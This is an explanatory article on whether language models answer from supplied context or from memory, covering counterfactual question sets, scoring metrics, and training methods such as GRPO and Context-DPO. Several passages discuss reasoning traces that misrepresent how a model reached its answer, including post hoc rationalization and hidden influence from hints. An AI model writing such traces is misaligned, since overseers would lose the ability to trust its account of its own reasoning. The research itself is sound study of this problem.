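# Retrieving evidence inside the chain of thought, and whether language models stay faithful to the context they are given

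## What it means to be faithful to a given context

A language model is context-faithful when it answers a question according to the text it was given, whether or not that text is true. This matters when people ask a model about a contract, a medical record, a page of search results, or the earlier part of a long conversation. Models often fail at this. Sometimes they overlook the relevant passage, and sometimes they answer from what they learned in training even though the passage supports a different answer. One response is to train models to find and quote the relevant passages as they reason, without calling an outside search tool. Evaluating this training takes care because an answer can look right for several different reasons.

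### Two sources for one answer

To answer a question, a language model can draw on its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training, and on the *context*, which is the text it receives along with the question. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, presents added context as a remedy for parametric knowledge that is incomplete or out of date, but observes that models often ignore it.

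Suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and is given this passage: "Marie Curie's birthplace was Kraków. She moved to Paris in 1891 to study." Someone has altered the passage. The true answer is Warsaw, which a large model will have seen many times in training. The context now supports "Kraków", while the model's parametric knowledge supports "Warsaw". *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) calls this a *context-memory conflict*.

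The model's memory can just as easily be wrong. If a model's training ended in 2025 and a user pastes in a staff list from 2026, the director's name it remembers may be out of date and the pasted one right. According to Augenstein, outright conflicts are rare in the text that real search systems return, so the Curie passage is more like a test than a typical document. It is useful because the passage and the model's memory give different answers. If the passage had kept the true birthplace, "Warsaw" would have matched both, and nobody could have told from the answer whether the model had read the passage.

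### Faithful to the text, to the world, or to the model's own reasoning

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a chain of thought that comes before the final answer, so there are three separate things to check. Context-faithfulness is whether the answer agrees with the supplied text, factual correctness is whether it agrees with the world, and *trace faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Four possible replies to the Curie question show how a reply can pass one check and fail another.

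| What happens | Answer | Context-faithful | Factually correct | Trace-faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace quotes the Kraków sentence, and the answer comes from it | Kraków | yes | no | yes |
| The trace quotes the Kraków sentence, then openly sets it aside for the remembered city | Warsaw | no | yes | yes |
| The trace attributes "Warsaw" to the passage, but the answer comes from parametric knowledge | Warsaw | no | yes | no |
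| The trace quotes the Kraków sentence, but the model simply picks the first option on a multiple-choice list | Kraków | yes | no | no |

Researchers disagree on whether a model should answer "Kraków". *When to Trust Context* (2025), for example, counts the true answer as correct even when the passage is misleading.

Trace faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because a model can produce a plausible trace that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) describe traces that interpret the evidence selectively to reach what looks like a predetermined conclusion, known as post hoc rationalization. Their standard for a good trace is deliberately narrow. If a model changes its answer because the prompt mentions a Stanford professor's opinion, the trace should show that influence,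 whether or not the model ought to defer to professors.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same idea in terms of paths. Reasoning is faithful when information flows from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and unfaithful when some of it bypasses the trace. By their criteria, a trace should contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency) and include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer (completeness), and changing the trace should change the answer (necessity). Necessity is the one criterion a reader can't check from a transcript, because testing it requires changing the trace, for example by replacing "Kraków" with "Gdańsk", and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

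Models differ a good deal in how often their reasoning traces acknowledge the influence of a hint in the prompt. Jia and colleagues had four other language models judge traces from cases where a hint had changed a model's answer to a hard science question. The judges found that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, two openly available reasoning models.

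### Three ways to fail

A model can miss evidence, such as a birthplace given on page 30 of a long biography, and may instead answer "Warsaw" from parametric knowledge or "Paris" from a more prominent line.

A model can also find the evidence and override it, as when the trace quotes the Kraków sentence but the answer is still "Warsaw". This is called *parametric override*. In other cases, the context does not contain the answer. If the birthplace sentence is deleted, the faithful reply is that the passage does not give Curie's birthplace. Answering "Warsaw" would be factually correct but unfaithful, because nothing in the passage supports it.

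All three failures can produce the same answer, so researchers have to vary what the model receives to tell which one occurred. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long histories, first checks that a question is answerable when the system receives the relevant evidence directly, then checks whether a simple search can reach that evidence. If the search can reach it but the system still fails, the study supplies the evidence explicitly and checks whether the system then succeeds. In most errors the evidence was reachable, and the harder step was selecting it and presenting it in a form the model could use.

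The share of errors made with the evidence already retrieved varies by test, however. *ETAMem* (2026) reports results for a conversational memory system on two sets of questions about long conversations. On LongMemEval-S, the system answered 17.0% of questions wrongly. It had already retrieved the evidence in 14.8% of all questions that it got wrong, or nearly nine-tenths of its errors. On LoCoMo, 60.4% of the errors involved missing or incomplete evidence. In one case of partial retrieval, the system had to count the fruits mentioned across several conversations and came up one short because it missed the one from May 25. Both studies test systems that fetch text from a store, so their percentages do not carry over directly to a model given the whole text in its prompt. Some errors made with the evidence retrieved are also mistakes in combining facts rather than parametric overrides.

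Override is easier to isolate when an experimenter controls the conflict. Sun and colleagues told six models to ignore their own knowledge and answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its parametric knowledge than when the two agreed, the widest gap of the six. Some of those passages were absurd (one attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party), so part of the gap may be due more to the absurdity than to the conflict itself.

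*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives the fullest count of answers made without evidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues paired each question with two contexts, one sufficient and one in which they had removed, blurred or replaced the key information, and told 39 models to reply "I don't know" when the context was insufficient. In 35 of the models, answering with insufficient context was substantially more common than declining with sufficient context. Google's Gemma-4-31B, one of the better performers, answered 23.0% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7.5% of those it should have answered. Sometimes the unsupported answer matched the true one, which Zhang and colleagues call *internal knowledge leakage*. This grew with model size in most model families. Frequent "I don't know" replies don't prove that a model is faithful, since Olmo-3-7B declined 48% of the questions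 whose context contained the answer.

### Reasoning traces and two kinds of retrieval

A reasoning trace is ordinary generated text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential Chinese reasoning model, shows that it needs little structure. During training, the developers used a template that told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. They rewarded only correct final answers and the proper format, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. With this training, the first version of the model improved its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts.

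Unlike a mathematics problem, a question about a document does not contain its own premises, and longer reasoning does not by itself keep a model to the text. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve models of the Qwen family with reasoning switched on and off, and ten of them answered without evidence more often with it on. The rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 32.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. A model can use its reasoning trace to consult the context, but it can also reason its way to an answer that the context does not support.

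The contents of the trace therefore matter, and retrieval can change them. In *external retrieval*, a separate component brings text to the model. Typically the system cuts a collection of documents into passages, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Alternatively, the model writes a query for a search engine, which returns results. In *native retrieval*, the model finds the relevant parts of the context it already has and restates them in its trace, without an outside tool or index. In the Curie case, the trace would copy out the Kraków sentence before drawing a conclusion.

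Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* that outside searches add delay and complexity and often leave the user's own text underused. Their method, CARE, instead trains models to retrieve evidence from the prompt as they reason. Their objection to outside searches is fair when the answer is already in the prompt, but native retrieval can't find an answer that isn't there, and a company's whole archive will not fit into one prompt. An index also returns stored text word for word, whereas a model generates its quotation one word at a time and can get it wrong. The two methods can be combined, with a search tool bringing in ten documents and the model then picking out the three sentences that matter.

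### Questions, scores and training methods

Much of the research uses *multi-hop questions*, which require facts from more than one place. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another links him to the band Malfunkshun, so Wood is the "bridge" between the two paragraphs. The question writers also marked the sentences needed to answer each question, which gives researchers a record of the *key evidence*. In one version of the test, the two relevant paragraphs are shuffled among eight *distractors*, paragraphs that a search returned but that aren't needed for the answer.

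Two scores for short answers go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. *Exact match* gives credit only if the answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

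$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can give a wordy right answer and a plainly wrong one the same score, which matters when it is used as a training signal. In one case from *SQuAD*, the reference is "monsoon trough" and the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring the article, two of the answer's four words match, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words appear, so recall is 2/2. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If the reference were "University of Paris" and the answer "University of Vienna", two of three words would match in each direction, and F1 would again be about 0.67.

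*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on requests paired with good responses. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model still learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but the text it predicts is now a desired response. Teaching native retrieval this way requires traces that already quote the right sentences, and labelling those sentences is expensive.

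*Reinforcement learning* needs no model response to copy. The model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many algorithms work from what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the advantage, a measure of how good an answer is relative to average. *Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), estimates that average by sampling a group of answers to the same question. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$,

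$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If one of four sampled answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.) *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question about which answer to prefer.

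GRPO typically applies one advantage to the whole output, including the reasoning trace. Suppose the model is given the unaltered Curie passage and only its final answer is rewarded. A trace in which the model finds the birthplace sentence and one in which it never consults the passage both end in "Warsaw", so they receive the same advantage.

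## How counterfactual question sets are built and scored

When a test uses unaltered passages, a model can answer from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the passage. An answer-only reward has the same problem. This happens often, because many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which is also standard training material. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the captain of Argentina's team, born in 1987, which ChatGPT could answer with or without the passage.

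To test whether a model uses the passage it is given, researchers change the passage so that relying on memory no longer produces the expected answer. Questions paired with such passages form a *counterfactual question set*. The simplest change replaces a single name with another.

### Swapping one name

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) developed *entity substitution*, the technique that later sets build on. One item pairs the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" with a passage that begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". A named-entity recognizer, which marks names, dates and numbers in text, confirms that the recorded answer, "Germany", is an entity and labels its type. A program then replaces every "Germany" in the passage with another entity of the same type. In the altered passage the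 United States declares war on Taiwan, and "Taiwan" becomes the expected answer. The model in the paper's example still answered "Germany".

Automatic answer swaps damage some passages. Longpre and colleagues graded a sample in which the replacements came at random from other answers in the dataset, and found 84% of the substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Human readers picked out the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals, so even a perfectly faithful model would probably lose some points.

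The replacement also has to be plausible. Longpre and colleagues swapped in entities of the wrong type, so that "the United Nations" guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When a name replaced a date or number, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. The model may be right to reject an absurd passage, so such passages are a weak test of faithfulness. Even a replacement of the right type can be odd, such as a war on Taiwan in 1917. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) took more realistic replacements from two datasets that record alternative answers to the same questions, but this yielded only 448 items from one and 55 from the other.

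Random substitution is much easier to scale. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) applied it to 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and kept 99,094. An AI research agent carried out the project and drafted the paper under human supervision. For each question, the program looks in a bank of 76,953 entities for a replacement of the right type and roughly similar length, and it drops the question if the replacement already appears in the passage. In one resulting passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous.

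The program replaces strings without checking whether the resulting passage makes sense. In one passage, the actor David Soul is now born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same swap turns the Chicago White Sox into the Amritsar White Sox. When the program replaces a person's name, it leaves the pronouns unchanged. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 items in a random sample passed four automatic checks, but this is weak evidence of quality because the sample came only from the SQuAD half and the checks mostly confirm what the program had already enforced, such as that the new name is present and the passage has changed.

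The set also leaves out many kinds of question. Of the items the program dropped, 64% had answers it could not match to a named entity, such as descriptions or yes/no answers. Ju and colleagues have not yet tested any models on the set, which they intend mainly for training.

### Scoring the answer

With an altered passage, the answer itself gives some indication of its source. Longpre and colleagues first set aside the questions that a model gets wrong with the original passage. They sort the remaining answers into those that match the altered passage ("Taiwan"), those that match the original answer ("Germany") and everything else. If $p_c$ is the share that match the altered context and $p_o$ the share that match the original answer, then $p_o$ is the rate of parametric override. A *source preference* score compares the two shares. Theirs is the *memorization ratio*:

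$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_c}$$

If a model gives the substituted answer, such as "Taiwan", on 50% of items, the original answer on 20% and something else on 30%, its memorization ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

These shares depend on what counts as a match. Longpre and colleagues used exact match, which suited models that reply with a bare name. Chat models usually reply in sentences, so *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) credits a reply to the context if it contains the context's answer, unless it negates that answer or also gives the original one. By this rule, the chat model Llama-2-7B gave the context's answer to 61.5% of the paper's simplest questions, but only 0.5% of its replies matched that answer exactly.

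Here is how some possible replies to the altered Taiwan passage would fare.

| Reply | Exact match | Counts for the context | Counts for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | 1 | yes | no |
| "According to the passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan." | 0 | yes | no |
| "The passage names Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany." | 0 | no | yes |
| "Germany" | 0 | no | yes |
| "Austria-Hungary" | 0 | no | no |
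| "April 6, 1917" | 0 | no | no |

Token F1 does not separate faithful answers from overrides in the longer replies. The faithful sentence in the second row scores 0.20, and the override in the third row scores 0.22 because it is one word shorter.

The last two rows show why a wrong answer doesn't prove parametric override. "April 6, 1917" is a misreading. "Austria-Hungary" probably does come from memory, since the United States fought it too, but it doesn't count as override because it differs from the recorded answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute answer after an ordinary substitution. In 47.5% of cases the model produced something that wasn't in the passage, and in 17.5% it copied an unrelated phrase. 12.5% were correct answers that the dataset didn't list, and 20% were variants of the original or substitute answer, such as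 "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy phrases from the passage. It almost never gave the original answer, because the altered passage usually no longer contained it. The model still failed on at least 15% of altered passages whose originals it had handled correctly, and recalling the old answer can't explain those failures.

A correct answer on the original passage also doesn't show that the model remembers the fact, because a model that reads well but has no memory of the fact would get it right too. A tester can check for memory by asking the question without the passage. Longpre and colleagues instead compared new questions whose answers had appeared in the model's question-answering training with new questions whose answers had not. T5, an early text-generating model from Google, had a memorization ratio of 27.1% on the first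 group and 1.5% on the second. On the first group, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version of the model to at least 50% in the largest.

Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. It also raised exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model also learned to rely more on ordinary passages.

### Altering a chain of facts

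Bi and colleagues built *ConFiQA* to test whether a model takes both single facts and chains of facts from the context. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom), and chose entities from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would have learned the real facts well. GPT-4 wrote a description around each fact, and a program then replaced the last element of the triple throughout the text.

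The set has three parts of 6,000 items each. In *QA*, a question needs one fact, and that fact is false. In *MR* (multi-hop reasoning), it needs two to four facts, one of which is false. In *MC* (multi-conflicts), every fact in the chain is false. One MC question asks who is head of state of the country of which the English footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen. The real country is the United Kingdom, and its head of state is Charles III. In the altered context, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

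A model can mix reading and memory when it follows a chain. It might accept from the context that Moore is American, then recall who leads the United States. It would answer "Joe Biden" (the real president in the dataset), which matches neither the context nor the real chain.

Such answers fall outside the memorization ratio, which can make it misleading. On MC, GPT-4o gave the remembered answer less often than the much smaller Qwen2-7B, on 30.3% of questions against 43.7%. Its memorization ratio was still higher, at 94.8% against 81.4%, because it gave the context's answer on only 1.6% of questions. The remaining 68% or so of its replies counted for neither source, and the published scores don't show how many were half-remembered chains, misreadings or objections to the passage.

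The simpler QA part provides more direct evidence that a model's memory can override the context. GPT-4o gave the remembered answer 56.7% of the time and the context's answer 12.1% of the time. Bi and colleagues found that the more advanced models of 2024 tended to be less faithful to the context than older ones.

They also used the set for training. Their method, Context-DPO, applies *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Both responses are short chains of reasoning that a program assembles from templates. The preferred one follows the false context and ends in "Željko Komšić". The rejected one, which Bi and colleagues call stubborn, follows the real facts to "Charles III". For an input $x$, let $\rho(y)$ measure how much more likely a response $y$ has become since training began:

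$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model as it started. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the fixed copy. The loss falls as the faithful response gains on the stubborn one.

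On the QA part, Context-DPO training raised the share of Qwen2-7B's answers that followed the context from 24.0% to 74.3%. A prompt that combined an instruction with wording that treats the passage as someone's opinion achieved much of that gain without training, reaching 58.0%. For Llama-2-7B on chains with one false fact, the same kind of prompt reached 52.0% and Context-DPO reached 54.3%, so training added little. The contrast between faithful and unfaithful responses seems to matter, because supervised fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone left Qwen2-7B at 24.8%. But in every training pair the passage is false and the preferred response follows it, so the training data include no cases in which the model should doubt the passage.

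### Rewriting the whole passage

Entity substitution leaves most of the text intact, including sentences that a model may have seen in training. Wu and colleagues changed more of the text when they built CofCA. They had a language model replace the names, noun phrases and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, then had the passages translated into Chinese and back to change their wording. People checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new "facts" didn't exist there.

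One original passage begins "Radio City is India's first private FM radio station" and gives its start date as 3 July 2001. The rewritten version begins "Permission is Africa's second public FM radio station, launched on 4 August 2002". For each rewritten passage, a language model wrote three questions that need two, three and four facts respectively, along with a sub-question for every step. After human checks, the set had 900 questions and 2,700 sub-questions.

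A radio station called Permission isn't in any model's memory, so there is little for the context to override. The Taiwan item tests which of two sources a model relies on, but most of CofCA tests how well a model reads when memory can't help. A low CofCA score alone is therefore not evidence of parametric override. CofCA is still useful for testing native retrieval, and Wang and colleagues later used it for CARE.

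GPT-4 scored 69.9% by exact match on a sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions and 53.1% on CofCA's two-step questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to memorized answers, but the two sets also differ in other ways. For a closer comparison, they put another 300 HotpotQA passages through the same process. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after they replaced key words, and 63.5% after they also paraphrased the passages. The effect of rewriting is probably closer to this 8-point drop than to the 17-point gap between the two sets.

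Some of the errors are also artifacts of scoring. Asked when Africa's second public FM radio station launched, GPT-4 answered "4 August 2002". The recorded answer was "2002", so exact match gave it zero. When Wu and colleagues had another model judge whether answers were equivalent, GPT-4's score on two-step questions rose from 53.1% to 57.6%. (Model judges have biases of their own.)

Wu and colleagues used the sub-questions to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. GPT-4 answered both sub-questions and the full question correctly in only 36.3% of the two-step cases, compared with 45.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 got the full question right in 44.3% of cases, and in about four-fifths of those it also got both sub-questions right, so the 36.3% figure does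 not mean that it usually reached its correct answers by luck. The most common partial failure, at 25.3%, was to get the first step right but miss both the second step and the final answer.

A model that answers the sub-questions correctly can find each fact when asked for it, but it may not have used those facts to answer the full question. Wu and colleagues did not grade the model's written reasoning.

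A more recent set does grade it. In August 2026, Chu, Liu and colleagues released TKFQA in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*. It has 10,130 questions, and each question's chain runs through a table, a text and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). In one chain, the table gives London as the capital of France, the text places London in the United States, and the knowledge graph contains a false fact about the United States. A question can start from France and ask for the false fact, or run in the opposite direction. The material for each question averages about 8,300 tokens.

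Chu and colleagues scored 14 models on the exact match of their final answers and on how well the entities in their written chains matched those in the reference chain. Every model scored lower on the chain than on the final answer.

| Model | Final answer (%) | Reasoning chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8 | 34.7 |

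In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong entity partway through and still reached the right answer. Grok-4.3 probably didn't guess most of its right answers, since the chains contain false links that a model wouldn't know from memory. It may have left steps out of its written reasoning or found shortcuts through the material. The chain score compares what a model wrote with a reference, so a low score can reflect terse writing as well as bad reasoning. A high score doesn't establish that the trace is faithful either, because a model could write the reference chain after reaching its answer.

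Another limitation of TKFQA is that every chain passes through the same three kinds of source. Qwen3-8B answered 49.3% of the questions correctly without special training, and between 87.8% and 90.7%, depending on the method, after training on other items from the set. Some of that gain may come from learning this fixed layout.

### Taking the answer out

The context in all of these sets contains an answer, so a model that always picks out the most likely phrase can do well without checking whether the text supports it. FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues published in 2025, covers more situations. Ju and colleagues describe it as a set of 4,900 items whose contexts are unanswerable, inconsistent or counterfactual. For the First World War question, an unanswerable context would leave out the enemy's name, an inconsistent one would name Germany in one place and Taiwan in another, and a counterfactual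 one would name only Taiwan. A faithful model would decline to answer the first, report the disagreement in the second and answer "Taiwan" to the third.

FaithEval scores each item separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mixes the effect of the context with that of the question, since the answerable and unanswerable questions may differ in subject or difficulty. Their October 2026 set, PFaithBench, pairs each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. It has 3,344 pairs, with questions from HotpotQA, a similar multi-hop set, SQuAD and ConFiQA.

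One question is in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient one is the same passage without those words. A faithful model answers "1852" when given the first and "I don't know" when given the second.

Let $y^+$ be the reply to the sufficient context and $y^-$ the reply to the insufficient one. Answer accuracy, abstention accuracy and strict pair accuracy are then

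$$P(y^+ = \text{correct}), \qquad P(y^- = \text{"I don't know"}), \qquad P(y^+ = \text{correct and } y^- = \text{"I don't know"})$$

A model that always answers could score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Its average of 50% might look respectable, but its pair accuracy would be zero, as would the pair accuracy of a model that always declines.

| Model | Correct, sufficient context (%) | "I don't know", insufficient context (%) | Both (%) |
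|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 77.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 78.5 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4 | 43.4 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 87.8 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on had the highest pair accuracy of all 39 models. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on would have ranked above it on the usual measure, which includes only questions with sufficient context. But Qwen3.6-27B declines too rarely, and its pair accuracy is close to that of Olmo-3-7B, which declines too often.

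The ConFiQA questions in PFaithBench come with both true and false passages, which allows a direct comparison. Gemma-4-31B gave the passage's answer to 85.5% of the questions with true passages and 42.1% of those with false ones. It declined to answer 13.3% of the questions with false passages and gave a different answer from the passage's to the remaining 45% or so. In those cases it could have overridden the passage or misread it, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate the two.

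Faulty items may also partly explain the low scores with false passages. No model got more than 54.3% of those questions right, and Qwen3-0.6B, with reasoning on, did better than the much larger Gemma-4-31B. Human checkers confirmed that the insufficient passages lacked the answer, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe a similar check that the false passages clearly supported the intended answers.

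The measure of internal knowledge leakage also has a gap here, because it checks only for the recorded answer. For counterfactual questions, the recorded answer is the false one, so a model's answer is scored as wrong, but not as leakage, when it gives the real fact from memory.

A training experiment shows why it matters that each question comes with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for answering when the context was sufficient and declining when it was not. In one run, all the sufficient contexts came with multi-hop questions and the insufficient ones with single-hop questions. The model appears to have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. It declined 61.7% of the new single-hop questions it could have answered and answered 63.4% of the multi-hop questions it should have declined. When each training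 question came with both contexts, strict pair accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-hop questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-hop ones.

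## Experiments on when models ignore or override a passage

Counterfactual question sets show that models sometimes answer from memory even when the passage supports a different answer. They are less useful for determining when this happens, because any two sets differ in their questions, passages, instructions and scoring. Controlled experiments change one of these and keep the others fixed.

### The same fact under five tasks

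Sun and colleagues kept the facts fixed and varied the task. They took questions with at least two defensible answers and identified which one each model had in memory. An answer counted only if the model gave it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternative. They then paired each question with three kinds of passage: one supporting the remembered answer, one supporting a plausible rival, and one rewritten by GPT-4o to support an absurd rival.

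If the question is what caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the remembered answer might be a boulder thrown out by an asteroid, and the plausible alternative might be the pull of Mars's gravity. A passage that attributes the grooves to gravity then calls for a different answer in each task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | Gravity |
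| Context only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge | Gravity |
| Memory only | Answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage | Boulder |
| Context and memory | Give the passage's answer and its own | Both |
| Two passages | Read one passage for each answer, with no instruction about which to prefer | Both |

Conflict made little difference to copying, and some models copied slightly better from absurd passages. In every other task, all six models did worse when the right response contradicted their memory. The 31-point drop for GPT-5.2 described earlier comes from the context-only task.

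In the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 made the opposite error and relied on passages it had been told to ignore. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage supported a plausible rival answer, and 71.8% when the rival answer was absurd. It relied on plausible passages here even more than it had relied on its memory when told to ignore its memory. The model therefore has no fixed preference for one source, and a test with only one kind of instruction would have caught only one of the two errors.

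When given two passages, all six models were better at reporting a rival answer alongside the remembered one if the rival was absurd than if it was plausible. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an absurd rival and 59.7 with a plausible one.

To answer some questions, a model must combine a false premise from the context with a true fact from memory. For example, to say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, it has to accept the premise and recall that the tower is in Paris. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports two recurring failures on such questions. Models either ignored the premise or relied on it so heavily that they failed to use what they knew. Simple fine-tuning was of limited help because it tended to teach shortcuts or damage the stored knowledge that these questions require.

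### Well-known facts and convincing passages

Early experiments differed on how readily models change their answers to match a passage. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often kept to familiar answers after a name in the passage was swapped. Xie and colleagues later reported, according to Sun and colleagues' summary, that models often changed their answers when the contrary evidence was strong and convincing. Swapping a name can make a passage awkward, so the two results are compatible if a model's response depends on how coherent the passage is.

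Findings from those years may not hold for current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their estimate, 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had weakened. The effects that had mostly vanished include trouble finding facts in the middle of a long context and abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it.

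Both patterns nevertheless appear in the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested. The losses on the context-only task show that memory still influences the models' answers. To test persuasion, the researchers extended the plausible passages with an explanation of why the remembered answer was wrong. This helped on the context-only task and hurt on the memory-only task, as Xie's result would suggest. As a control, they repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition helped about as much as explanation on the context-only task, sometimes more, and did less harm on the memory-only task. Some of what looks like persuasion by argument may therefore come from seeing the same answer more often. With repetition, the remaining errors leaned towards whichever answer appeared most.

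How strongly a model remembers a fact also affects whether it follows a passage that contradicts it. Wikipedia page views give a rough estimate of that strength, on the assumption that popular subjects appear more often in training data. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) builds on an earlier analysis of five model families. That analysis found that models in every family were less likely to follow a contradicting document the more page views its subject had, with logistic regression coefficients between −0.38 and −0.50.

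The newer experiment used 200 questions, half about very popular subjects and half about obscure ones. In one condition, the user reported a source that contradicted the model's own answer earlier in the conversation. In another, the model received the document with an instruction to answer only from it. Under that instruction, all eight model configurations gave the document's false answer between 95.0% and 99.0% of the time and never gave the true one, so models do not always override a passage that contradicts a famous fact.

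That is hard to reconcile with the losses on Sun and colleagues' context-only task, which used much the same instruction. The most likely explanation is that the test material differed. Jeripity Venkata replaced one name or occupation with another of the same type and dropped the implausible cases. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, some of them absurd, and questions that might require paraphrase or inference to answer.

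### Memory helps even when there is nothing to override

Models can also do worse on altered passages than on ordinary ones without any conflict between the passage and the model's memory. When a passage is true and familiar, a model may find it easier to follow, or may recover the answer from memory despite misreading the passage, and altering the passage removes that help.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of help from memorized facts on its own. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They produced ten versions of every article, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. Fifteen people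 spent about 200 hours checking the material and corrected nearly half of the question-answer pairs that an AI agent had drafted.

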